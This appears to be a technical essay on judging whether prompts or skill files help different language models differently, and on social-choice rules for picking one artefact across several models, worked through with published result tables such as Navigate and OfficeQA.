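The noise seems large. Claude Sonnet 4's average score with the skills varied by 3.6 points over three runs, even though the models ran at temperature 0. If the errors in different combinations were independent, this variation would imply an error of more than 20 points in one run of one combination, and about 13 points after averaging three runs. The confidence interval for Sonnet's gains on first attempts implies that those gains had a standard deviation of only about 10 points, so noise could account for all of their variation. This estimate is very rough, because three runs are too few to measure variability well,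 and a change that affected a whole run would move the average without making individual combinations less reliable. Yang and Fan also advise caution about individual combinations.

Repeated runs could separate the two explanations. A tester would split each model's runs into two halves, calculate each skill's gain separately in each half, and correlate the two sets of gains. If Sonnet's gains in one half correlated at 0.8 with its gains in the other, but not at all with DeepSeek's, the two models would really be responding differently to the same skills. If Sonnet's gains correlated no better between its own halves than with DeepSeek's, the apparent differences would be mostly noise. Each half needs its own baseline runs, because random error in a shared baseline would make the halves look more alike than they are.

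Yang and Fan's three runs allow a crude version of this check, but their paper doesn't report one. More runs would help. If a single run has a reliability of 0.2, the average of three runs has a reliability of 0.43, and the average of ten has a reliability of 0.71.

### Opposite gains on data-science tasks

Three studies show how an apparent reversal can mislead. In the first, a data-science experiment by Wei-Jung Huang, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one skill for each of four kinds of work, such as cleaning data or writing database queries. Huang then tested each full skill and three shortened versions, running each task three times and using a majority vote to decide whether the model had passed.

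Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 7.1 points and GPT-4o-mini lost 5.4 with the skill version that kept the core procedure and the worked examples. On 56 tasks, that is four more passes for Gemini and three fewer for GPT-4o-mini. Even if no other results changed, chance alone would make all four changes gains one time in 16, and all three changes losses one time in eight. Neither difference is significant at the 5% level. They were also among the largest of 36 comparisons (nine model configurations, each with four versions of each skill).

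Across all nine configurations, this version turned 20 failures into passes and 19 passes into failures. Huang also compared compact models, standard frontier models and models set to reason at length, and found no reliable effect in any group. The experiment was too small to rule out effects of a few points, so some models may really have responded differently, but the changes of +7.1 and −5.4 are weak evidence that they did.

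### Eight questions and two models

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) reports a reversal with much stronger statistics. Singh asked GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini eight questions about Harold Hotelling's economic model, in which two rival firms choose their locations and prices. One prompt, "commitment", told the language model to state its analytical framework and commit to it before solving the problem. Another, "separation", told it to state principles, then make predictions, then decide. Each language model answered every question nine times under each condition, and GPT-5.2 marked the answers out of 10.

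| Model | Commitment | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | +0.21 | −0.40 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.63 | +0.31 |

Singh describes both columns as significant crossovers, with p-values of 0.040 and 0.002. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no true effect.) But these p-values are for whether the two models' gains differ, not whether one gain is above zero and the other below it. The first column would look much the same if commitment harmed GPT-5-mini and had no effect on GPT-4.1-mini. Singh tested four prompts, and only the 0.002 result would remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

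The comparison between the two prompts is more persuasive. GPT-4.1-mini did better with commitment than with separation on at least six of the eight questions, and GPT-5-mini did better with separation on seven, so the ranking of the two prompts probably reverses on these questions. This is weak support for Singh's broader conclusion that such prompts affect reasoning models and standard models differently. The comparison includes only one model of each kind, both from OpenAI, and any other difference between them could be responsible.

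### A reversal that depended on the wording

The third case met a higher statistical standard than the other two, but part of it still failed to hold up. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked two small models trivia questions and then objected to the answers. A simple objection expressed doubt and asked whether the model was sure, while an emotional one said the answer was upsetting. The researchers counted how often each objection made a model change a correct answer to a wrong one.

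Llama-3.2-1B switched in response to only the emotional objection on 32 questions and only the simple one on 8. Qwen2.5-1.5B showed the opposite pattern, with 13 questions for only the emotional objection and 32 for only the simple one. Both differences were significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the result would pass Gail and Simon's test.

However, each kind of objection was a single fixed sentence. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) spread five versions of each sentence over a larger set of questions. For the four models the researchers had chosen in advance, the table gives the number of questions on which only one kind of objection made the model switch.

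| Model | Emotional only | Simple only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15 | 49 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30 | 35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45 | 19 |

The largest effect in the first study, on Llama-3.2-1B, disappeared. The reversal between the two families remained, because Llama-3.1-8B still switched more often after emotional objections, while both Qwen models still switched more often after simple ones.

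The first result may have been accurate for the original sentences. That would be enough for a developer choosing between two finished skill files, who only needs to know about those files. But it can't support a general claim, such as that one model needs detailed advice and another needs brief advice, because rewording the same advice might reverse the result.

The same study found two other ways to change a result without changing either text. Lowering the numerical precision of a model's calculations changed about one outcome in ten. Redefining the outcome could also change which objection appeared more harmful. Qwen2.5-1.5B switched to wrong answers more often after the simple objection than after the emotional one. When the researchers also counted answers that the model withdrew without replacing, the emotional objection appeared more harmful, but the difference was not significant.

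### The minimum design for claiming a reversal

Someone who wants to claim that A is better for one model and B is better for another should do at least the following:

1. Choose the two texts, the two receivers and the definition of success before the test. If they come from a larger matrix, test them again on new tasks.
2. Run both texts on the same tasks, in the same harness and at the same numerical precision, and check that neither receiver is close to 0% or 100%.
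3. Repeat every run, then compare the texts task by task. Treat related tasks as a group, and repeated attempts at one task as a single result.
4. Test the difference between A and B separately for each receiver. Both differences must be distinguishable from zero, in opposite directions.
5. Correct for every comparison made, including those that didn't work out. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, does this for all pairs of models by default.
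6. Run one text twice as if it were two different artefacts. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes a similar check with two samples from the same model. If the analysis finds a reversal here, something is wrong with it.

A claim about a kind of advice also requires several wordings of each text, and a claim about a kind of model requires several models of each kind.

The number of tasks needed to confirm a reversal depends mostly on the size of the differences. Suppose the two texts, A and B, lead to different results on 30% of tasks, and A is truly 10 points better for one receiver while B is 10 points better for the other. A tester needs about 240 tasks for an 80% chance of confirming both differences. If each difference is only 5 points, the tester needs about 1,000.

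## Combining usefulness over many receivers when their rankings disagree

Even when a reversal is real, a publisher may have to release one text for several models. Many rules can turn a gain matrix into a single choice, and the common ones give different answers on one published matrix.

### Five prompts on five models

*PMPO* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tuned a prompt separately on each of five models. The method hides one part of the prompt at a time and measures how much less probable the correct answers become. A model then rewrites the prompt, and the method keeps the version that makes the correct answers most probable. The researchers tested every prompt on every model with Navigate, a set of 250 questions about whether someone who follows a list of directions ends up back at the start. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and each column is named after the model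 on which its prompt was tuned.

| Receiver | 0.5B prompt | DeepSeek prompt | LLaMA prompt | 14B prompt | 32B prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 58.0 | 56.8 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | 61.2 | 77.2 | 70.0 | 64.0 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 70.8 | 79.2 | 80.0 | 85.2 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2 | 94.8 | 89.6 | 96.0 | 95.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 97.2 | 94.8 | 95.2 | 97.2 | 98.0 |

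Zhao and colleagues conclude that prompts consistently perform best on the model they came from. That holds for four of the five receivers (with a tie for the smallest), but LLaMA-3.1-8B solved 15 more questions with the 32B prompt than with its own. Models' scores with their own prompts may also be slightly inflated, because they probably include the questions used in tuning. Tuning used up to 50 questions, and the scores correspond to whole numbers of questions out of all 250.

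No prompt dominates another. Some of these reversals are tiny, since the LLaMA prompt beats the DeepSeek prompt by two questions on LLaMA-3.1-8B and by one on Qwen2.5-32B, and loses everywhere else. If we nevertheless take the scores as exact, the main rules give these results, with the best value in each column in bold:

| Prompt | Mean score | Worst score | Largest regret | Borda points | Majority wins |
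|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 75.7 | **58.0** | 16.0 | 8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | **80.6** | 56.8 | **6.8** | 9 | 2 |
| LLaMA | 76.2 | 46.4 | 11.6 | 6 | 0 |
| 14B | 78.5 | 50.0 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 3 |
| 32B | 79.2 | **58.0** | 18.8 | **14.5** | **4** |

The 32B prompt wins both kinds of vote but has the largest regret. The DeepSeek prompt has the best mean, though most receivers do better with the 32B prompt.

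### The weighted mean

The usual way to combine usefulness over many receivers is to take the mean. Huang and colleagues, for example, averaged over receivers when they compared skill-writing models. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) describe averaging as the "unspoken utilitarian" principle behind most benchmarks, because it adds up benefits without regard to who gets them.

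With weights w(r) that add up to 1, the mean gain of artefact a is

Σ w(r) × [score(r with a) − score(r alone)] = Σ w(r) × score(r with a) − Σ w(r) × score(r alone)

The last sum doesn't contain a, so subtracting baselines lowers every artefact's mean by the same amount and can't change the artefacts' order. We can therefore rank them even though Zhao and colleagues don't report unaided scores for all five models.

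Taking the mean assumes that one point is worth the same on every receiver. This is reasonable if each receiver is weighted by its share of the tasks people will run, because the weighted mean is then the expected share of tasks solved, and a solved task counts the same whichever receiver solved it.

If the aim is to measure the advice's quality, the assumption is harder to defend, because a one-point gain near 100% removes a larger share of the remaining errors. On the log-odds scale, the 32B prompt has the highest average, at 1.89, and the DeepSeek prompt falls to third, at 1.73, behind the 14B prompt. The ranking by mean therefore depends on the scale, and the data can't show which scale is right.

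The combined ranking can also depend heavily on one receiver. DeepSeek-1.5B solved 47 more questions with its own prompt than with the 32B prompt, while the other four receivers together solved 30 more with the 32B prompt. If those four split the remaining tasks equally, the DeepSeek prompt is ahead overall only when DeepSeek-1.5B handles more than about 14% of the tasks.

### The worst case

A cautious publisher might choose the artefact whose lowest result with any receiver is highest. This rule ignores how many people use each receiver, and it requires comparing results directly across receivers to find which does worst.

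Qwen2.5-0.5B scores lowest with all five prompts, so the rule gives the same ranking as that model alone, and the other four models' scores have no effect. Navigate has yes/no questions, so 58% is not much better than guessing, and the model may hardly be doing the task. Its two best prompts have identical scores, which could happen if it gave the same answer to every question with both.

Using gains instead of scores can change the result. In *WikiSkill*, Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026) had models write skills from their own attempts, with a permanent record of what had failed. They gave skills from two Qwen models to five receivers on ALFWorld. The table shows the success rates, with gains in brackets.

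| Receiver | Alone | Skills from Qwen-3.5-4B | Skills from Qwen-3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 24.4 | 53.7 (+29.3) | 57.0 (+32.6) |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 34.7 | 69.2 (+34.5) | 70.2 (+35.5) |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 52.8 | 72.1 (+19.3) | 77.6 (+24.8) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.4 | 66.9 (+16.5) | 66.9 (+16.5) |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 85.9 | 87.3 (+1.4) | 86.8 (+0.9) |
| Mean | 49.6 | 69.8 (+20.2) | 71.7 (+22.1) |

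(Each result is an average over three separately written sets of skills, so strictly the columns compare two sources of skills.)

The 27B skills have a mean 1.9 points higher than the 4B skills, whether or not the baselines are subtracted. Their lowest score is also higher, 57.0 against 53.7, with both lowest scores coming from the weakest model. But their smallest gain is lower, +0.9 against +1.4, so ranking by smallest gain favors the 4B skills. Both smallest gains are on Gemini-3.5-Flash, which could gain at most 14 points because it already solved 86% of the tasks. Ranking this way lets half a point on the model with the least to gain outweigh 5.5 points on Qwen-3.6-27B.

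### Minimax regret

A receiver's *regret* with an artefact is the number of points it loses by not having the best artefact tested for it:

regret(a, r) = best score of r with any artefact − score(r with a)

*Minimax regret* means choosing the artefact with the smallest maximum regret. The largest regret with the DeepSeek prompt is 6.8 points, which LLaMA-3.1-8B loses by not having the 32B prompt. With the 32B prompt, DeepSeek-1.5B loses 18.8 points.

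Baselines cancel out of regrets too, because both scores in the formula come from the same receiver. Unlike the worst-score rule, this rule doesn't let a model that does badly with every text decide the outcome. It still counts a 6.8-point loss on one model as much as a 6.8-point loss on another. On the log-odds scale, the 14B prompt has the smallest maximum regret, though it doesn't come first under any of the rules in the table.

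Adding a new artefact can change the rule's choice even if nobody would deploy the new one. Suppose someone writes a prompt that raises LLaMA-3.1-8B to 92% but gives poor results on the other models. Every other prompt's regret on LLaMA-3.1-8B rises by 6 points. The largest regret is now 12.8 for the DeepSeek prompt and 12.0 for the LLaMA prompt, so the rule switches from the DeepSeek prompt to the LLaMA prompt, although neither prompt's scores have changed.

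### Borda count and pairwise majority

Voting rules use only each receiver's ranking, so they avoid comparing scores across receivers. In a *Borda count*, an artefact gets one point for each rival it beats on a receiver and half a point for each tie. Under *pairwise majority*, one artefact beats another if more receivers do better with it than with the other.

Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, recommend rankings for benchmarks whose tasks have different units. In their example, three systems get error scores on six tasks, with scores between 10 and 15 on one task and a few hundredths on another. The order by total score is A, B, C, but the order by ranks is C, B, A. They also simulated 20 systems on 20 tasks and replaced some tasks' scores with ones that reversed the true order. Two to five altered tasks were enough to ruin the ranking by means, while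 it took 10 or 11 to ruin the ranking by the best Borda method.

This protection matters less for Navigate, where all scores are percentages on the same questions and no receiver can produce a huge score. Rankings also discard the size of each lead. On Qwen2.5-32B, the 32B prompt solves eight more questions than the DeepSeek prompt and gets four more Borda points. On DeepSeek-1.5B, the DeepSeek prompt solves 47 more questions than the 32B prompt and also gets four more points. Even a one-question lead, such as the 14B prompt's over the 32B prompt on Qwen2.5-14B, counts as a full win, although it could easily be noise.

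Borda's insensitivity to the size of a gain makes it harder for a publisher to game the result. Tuning a skill heavily for one popular model can raise the skill's mean a lot but earns it only a few Borda points. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) reports that mean win rate, which always gives the same order as Borda, makes a leaderboard harder to manipulate. A model already near the top may still need only a few well-chosen improvements to move up.

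Borda also depends on which other artefacts are in the test. If only the three smallest receivers are counted, the 32B prompt leads the DeepSeek prompt by 7.5 points to 7. Suppose the test also includes an early draft of the DeepSeek prompt, and each of the three receivers solves one question fewer with the draft than with the finished prompt. The finished prompt beats the draft on all three receivers and the 32B prompt beats the draft on two, so the DeepSeek prompt now wins by 10 points to 9.5. A publisher could therefore improve its entry's ranking by also submitting a worse draft.

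The same thing happens on real leaderboards. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, ranked language models by accuracy, speed and the length of their output on each of 57 subjects. On world history, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already ranked, moved Claude 3 Opus from above GPT-3.5 to below it. Such flips occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

Pairwise majority doesn't have this problem, because a vote between two artefacts ignores all others. On Navigate, the 32B prompt wins all four of its votes, which makes it the *Condorcet winner*. (With only the three smallest receivers, it ties one vote and wins the rest.) The weakness of pairwise majority is that it can go round in circles. On formal logic, Gordienko and colleagues found the following orders:

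| Measure | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Short output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 by two votes to one, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. If the three voters were receivers and the three candidates were prompts, no prompt would be best, because each would lose to one of the others.

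There are several ways to break such cycles. The *Kemeny* rule searches for the overall ranking that disagrees with the receivers on the fewest pairs, which quickly becomes hard to compute as the number of artefacts grows. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, favour *maximal lotteries*, which can return probabilities instead of a single winner. For the cycle above, each candidate would get one third. They list three properties that an evaluator might want:

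- A Condorcet winner comes first whenever there is one.
- Adding near-copies of a candidate doesn't change the result.
- If two separate groups of voters choose the same winner, the combined group does too.

Borda has only the last property. No rule that always names a definite winner can have both the first and the last, but maximal lotteries have all three. Picking a skill file at random is odd, though, and if three files each had a one-third chance, a publisher would probably treat the result as a three-way tie.

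### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every rule of this kind must have some such defect. In terms of guidance, the theorem concerns rules that take only each receiver's ranking of the artefacts and return an overall ranking. With at least two receivers and at least three artefacts, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
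- *Social ordering*: the result is a complete ranking with no cycles.
- *Weak Pareto*: if every receiver does better with a than with b, a ranks above b overall.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the overall order of a and b depends only on how each receiver orders a and b, not on the other artefacts.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no single receiver's strict preferences always decide the result.

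Borda count violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, as the draft of the DeepSeek prompt showed, and pairwise majority gives no ordering when the majority preferences form a cycle. Ranking prompts by how well they work on one reference model makes that model the dictator, because its ranking alone determines the result.

The theorem doesn't apply to the mean, because the mean uses the size of the scores as well as their order. The mean score of a doesn't depend on whether anyone tested c, so adding c can't change the order of a and b. But using the mean requires assuming that points are comparable across receivers. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) makes the same distinction between "cardinal" benchmarks, which combine scores, and "ordinal" ones, which combine rankings. Zhang and Hardt tested seven cardinal and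 eleven ordinal benchmarks and found that the more the rankings of models differed across tasks, the more trivial changes shifted the overall result. If the same is true of receivers, the overall result is least stable when their rankings differ most, which is also when the choice of rule matters most.

Arrow's theorem also doesn't rule out a consistent combined ranking for a particular matrix. The votes on Navigate happen to give a complete order without cycles: 32B, 14B, DeepSeek, 0.5B, LLaMA. Gordienko and colleagues looked for patterns in the rankings that guarantee such an order. One is *single-peakedness*, which means the candidates can be lined up so that each voter has one favourite point and likes candidates less the further they are from it on either side. The three measures they used on each subject often, but not always, gave single-peaked rankings. In 1,426 of 3,486 combinations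 of models and measures, the pattern held for all 57 subjects.

Guidance can naturally be arranged along a line by level of detail. Each receiver might have an ideal amount of detail and do worse with more or less. Yu and colleagues' results for concise, moderate and detailed skills can be used to check this. All four Qwen3 models fit the pattern, since none of them did worst with moderate skills. But two of the three Gemma3 models did, so the guarantee doesn't extend to them. A tester who finds the pattern in one model family should check it again before relying on it for another.

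### Stochastic dominance

Some rules only remove artefacts that nobody has a good reason to choose, without picking a winner from the rest. Ordinary dominance is one such rule, and it compares each receiver only with itself. Its assumptions are very weak, but it removes no artefacts on Navigate.

*Stochastic dominance* removes more because it ignores which receiver got which gain. Artefact a stochastically dominates b if, for every possible gain g, at least as large a share of receivers gains g or more with a as with b, and a larger share does so for some g. With equal weights, the test is to sort each column from lowest to highest and compare the columns entry by entry. The gains on OfficeQA, the test about old Treasury bulletins, come from Tang and colleagues:

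| Receiver | Alone | Skills from Qwen-3.5-4B | Skills from Qwen-3.6-27B | Skills from Gemini-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 30.2 | −1.7 | −4.8 | +2.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 35.9 | +4.4 | +4.0 | +4.6 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 42.1 | +10.8 | +11.6 | +10.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 43.3 | −1.2 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 48.6 | −0.1 | −0.9 | +12.1 |

The Gemini skills stochastically dominate the 27B skills. Sorted from lowest to highest, the gains are 0.1, 2.0, 4.6, 10.4 and 12.1 for the Gemini skills and −4.8, −0.9, 0.9, 4.0 and 11.6 for the 27B skills, so the Gemini gain is larger at every rank. The Gemini skills aren't better for every receiver, though, because Qwen-3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B do slightly better with the 27B skills.

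This makes sense for a publisher who doesn't mind which models benefit, but it doesn't help someone who runs only Qwen-3.6-27B. It also assumes that a 4-point gain on one model is worth the same as a 4-point gain on another. As with the worst case, the result depends on the models' baselines. If we sort by score instead of gain, the 27B skills lead in the middle position by 44.2 to 43.4, and the dominance disappears.

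A publisher who dislikes very low results can use *second-order* stochastic dominance, which compares running totals of the sorted list, starting from the lowest. On Navigate, the DeepSeek prompt's running totals are above those of the LLaMA and 14B prompts at every step. This rules out those two and leaves the 0.5B, DeepSeek and 32B prompts. The 0.5B prompt remains mainly because it scores three questions higher than the DeepSeek prompt on the weakest model.

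### A veto on negative transfer

Another way to shorten the list is to reject any artefact that makes at least one receiver perform worse than it does without the artefact. On OfficeQA, only the Gemini skills pass this test, and their margin on Gemma-4-31B is 0.1 points.

A veto is easiest to justify when a text does serious damage. On spreadsheet tasks, skills from Qwen-3.5-4B lowered Gemini-3.5-Flash's score from 50.5% to 18.1%. Tang and colleagues traced this to rules that had helped the small model avoid errors, such as writing Python commands on a single line. The rules kept Gemini from writing longer, complete scripts, and the extra checking steps could use up its allowance of actions. The publisher of a general-purpose skill would want to know about a 32-point loss even if the average across models were good.

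A veto needs a baseline for each receiver, but it uses only the sign of each gain, so points don't have to be comparable across receivers. However, it treats a loss of 0.1 points the same as a loss of 32, and it becomes stricter with every added receiver. Suppose a text truly adds 3 points to each of five models, and each measured gain has an independent standard error of 3.5 points. There is about a two in three chance that at least one measured gain will be negative. A better veto would reject a text only when the data clearly show a loss larger than a stated margin.

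A veto can also withhold guidance from models that would benefit from it. The original spreadsheet skill that Lan and colleagues tested harmed gpt-5.4-mini but helped two other models, which would lose it if it were rejected. If the publisher can attach a warning against using the skill with gpt-5.4-mini, that is better than withdrawing it.

Some papers report something close to a veto. *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an average for each receiver. It also reports that its skills improved results in 11 of 12 combinations of receiver and benchmark and tied in the other. The count is useful because an average alone could hide a loss.

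### Reporting only the undominated set

Instead of choosing one artefact, a tester can also publish every artefact that no other dominates, along with its row-by-row results. This requires no weights or comparisons between receivers, and users can look up the results for their own model.

It fails because it isn't selective enough. With more receivers, each artefact has more chances to come out ahead somewhere, and even one question can keep it on the list, as might happen with the LLaMA prompt. Someone whose model isn't in the matrix also gets no recommendation. The list is most useful as a first step, before the publisher applies a rule with stronger assumptions.

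A short list is more useful if its members suit different receivers. Suppose a publisher can offer two prompts for Navigate, and each user picks the better one for their model. The two with the most Borda points, 32B and 14B, would give an average of 80.4%, slightly less than the DeepSeek prompt alone. Both suit the stronger models, but neither helps DeepSeek-1.5B much. Offering the 32B and DeepSeek prompts instead would give 83.0%. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) makes a similar point about people who try the top few models on a leaderboard, and uses social choice theory to ensure that a large group with shared preferences finds something it likes near the top.

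### Near-duplicate receivers

The averaging and voting rules all depend on which models are in the matrix. On Navigate, adding a duplicate of LLaMA-3.1-8B brings the DeepSeek and 32B prompts to an exact tie at 80.3%, and adding a second puts the 32B prompt ahead, although the duplicates contain no new information. Under Borda, duplicates can instead favor the DeepSeek prompt. Adding two copies of DeepSeek-1.5B puts it in the lead with 17 points to the 14B prompt's 16.5. Copying a row doesn't change the worst score, the largest regret or ordinary dominance.

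Lanctot and colleagues reject rules that ignore copies of a task, because such rules give the evaluator no way to make one task count more than another. They make this criticism of *Nash averaging*, a method from game theory that also tends to put all the weight on a few tasks.

Whether nearly identical models should each get full weight depends on what the receivers represent. If two such models each handle 30% of a company's tasks, their shared preference should count for 60%, because that is how much of the work it affects. If a researcher wants to know how useful a text will be to models in general, the two models are closer to one piece of evidence, so they should share one weight.

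Dividing weights by family would keep the family with the most receivers from dominating the average, but the result depends on how the families are defined. Three of the five Navigate receivers are Qwen2.5 models. If Qwen, DeepSeek and LLaMA get a third each, the DeepSeek prompt has the best average, at 79.5%, and the 32B prompt has 76.1%. But DeepSeek-1.5B is a small Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its own larger model. If it counts as a Qwen model, and Qwen and LLaMA get half each, the 32B prompt leads with 81.8% to the DeepSeek prompt's 80.1%. Both groupings are defensible. A tester could instead group models by how similarly they respond to guidance, measured on a separate set of artefacts so that the results don't determine their own weights.

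*Metritocracy* (2025) addresses the related problem of choosing a few measures to represent a much larger set. One of its criteria is that if a large enough group of measures all rank a candidate near the top, the chosen few should reflect that. A tester who can run only four receivers could choose them the same way, starting from a quick test of many models.

### The cost of one artefact for all

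Anyone who can identify the receiver has the option of matching texts to models. The *cost of one artefact for all* is what they give up by not doing so:

cost = Σ w(r) × (best score of r with any artefact) − max over a of Σ w(r) × score(r with a)

On Navigate, the five receivers' best scores average 83.0% and the best single prompt averages 80.6%, a gap of 2.5 points before rounding. With only the three smallest receivers, the averages are 73.7% and 71.1%, a gap of about 2.7 points. This gap is the smallest average regret that any single artefact can achieve. It is zero only if one artefact is best or tied for best on every receiver with nonzero weight, and baselines don't affect it.

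Suppose a company runs 100,000 such tasks a month, divided equally among the five models. If it matched prompts to models, the models would solve about 2,500 more of them. The company can compare the value of solving those extra tasks with the expense of writing, testing and maintaining several prompts and sending each model the right one.

There is usually an option between giving all five receivers one prompt and giving each its own. If DeepSeek-1.5B uses its own prompt and the other four receivers use the 32B prompt, further matching would add less than 0.1 points. Tang and colleagues' spreadsheet results are similar. Of the three skill sources they tested on all five receivers, Qwen-3.6-27B was best for every receiver except Gemini-3.5-Flash, which scored 13.2 points higher with its own skills. Using Qwen-3.6-27B's skills for all five lowers the average score by 2.6 points, and letting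 Gemini-3.5-Flash use its own removes that loss.

The measured loss is usually too high, because each receiver's best score is partly luck. If all five prompts were equally good on every receiver and each score had an independent error of about 2 points, the formula would still give an average loss of about 1.3 points. Half of the Navigate loss could be noise, but noise could not explain the 47 questions lost on DeepSeek-1.5B. Retesting the chosen prompts on fresh tasks would remove this bias.

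The formula also needs a full matrix, with every artefact tested on every receiver. In Yu and colleagues' Qwen3 experiment, giving every model the same option instead of its own best one loses 3.5 points when the options are the original skill libraries and "no skills". The libraries they rewrote for each model beat the best shared option by 22.7 points on average. We can't attribute all of that gap to sharing, because nobody has tested one model's rewritten library on the others.

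### When the models in use change

A prompt's mean score depends on which models receive it, and developers replace their models often. Suppose a company stops using DeepSeek-1.5B and divides its tasks equally among the other four models. The DeepSeek prompt's average rises from 80.6% to 81.4%, and the 32B prompt's rises from 79.2% to 84.4%, so the 32B prompt becomes the better one to share. The loss from using one prompt for every model falls from 2.5 points to 0.1, although the prompts and the remaining models are unchanged.

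In general, the change in an artefact's mean gain between two dates has two parts:

Σ (new weight − old weight) × old gain + Σ new weight × (new gain − old gain)

The first sum comes from changes in which models people use, and the second from changes in how the models respond. If a publisher reports only that a skill's average gain fell from 8 points to 5, readers can't tell whether the skill stopped working on some model or more people now use models that already did well without it. The second sum also includes changes that occur when a company updates a model without renaming it.

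A new model has no old gain and no row in the matrix. Leaving it out gives it zero weight, and using the average of the other models assumes that it will respond as they do. The only reliable solution is to test it, starting with the two or three artefacts most likely to be chosen.

A publisher who reports an average should therefore state the exact versions of the receivers, their weights, what those weights measure (calls, users or tasks of this kind) and the date. Publishing the whole matrix is better, because readers who use a different mix of models can then apply their own weights.
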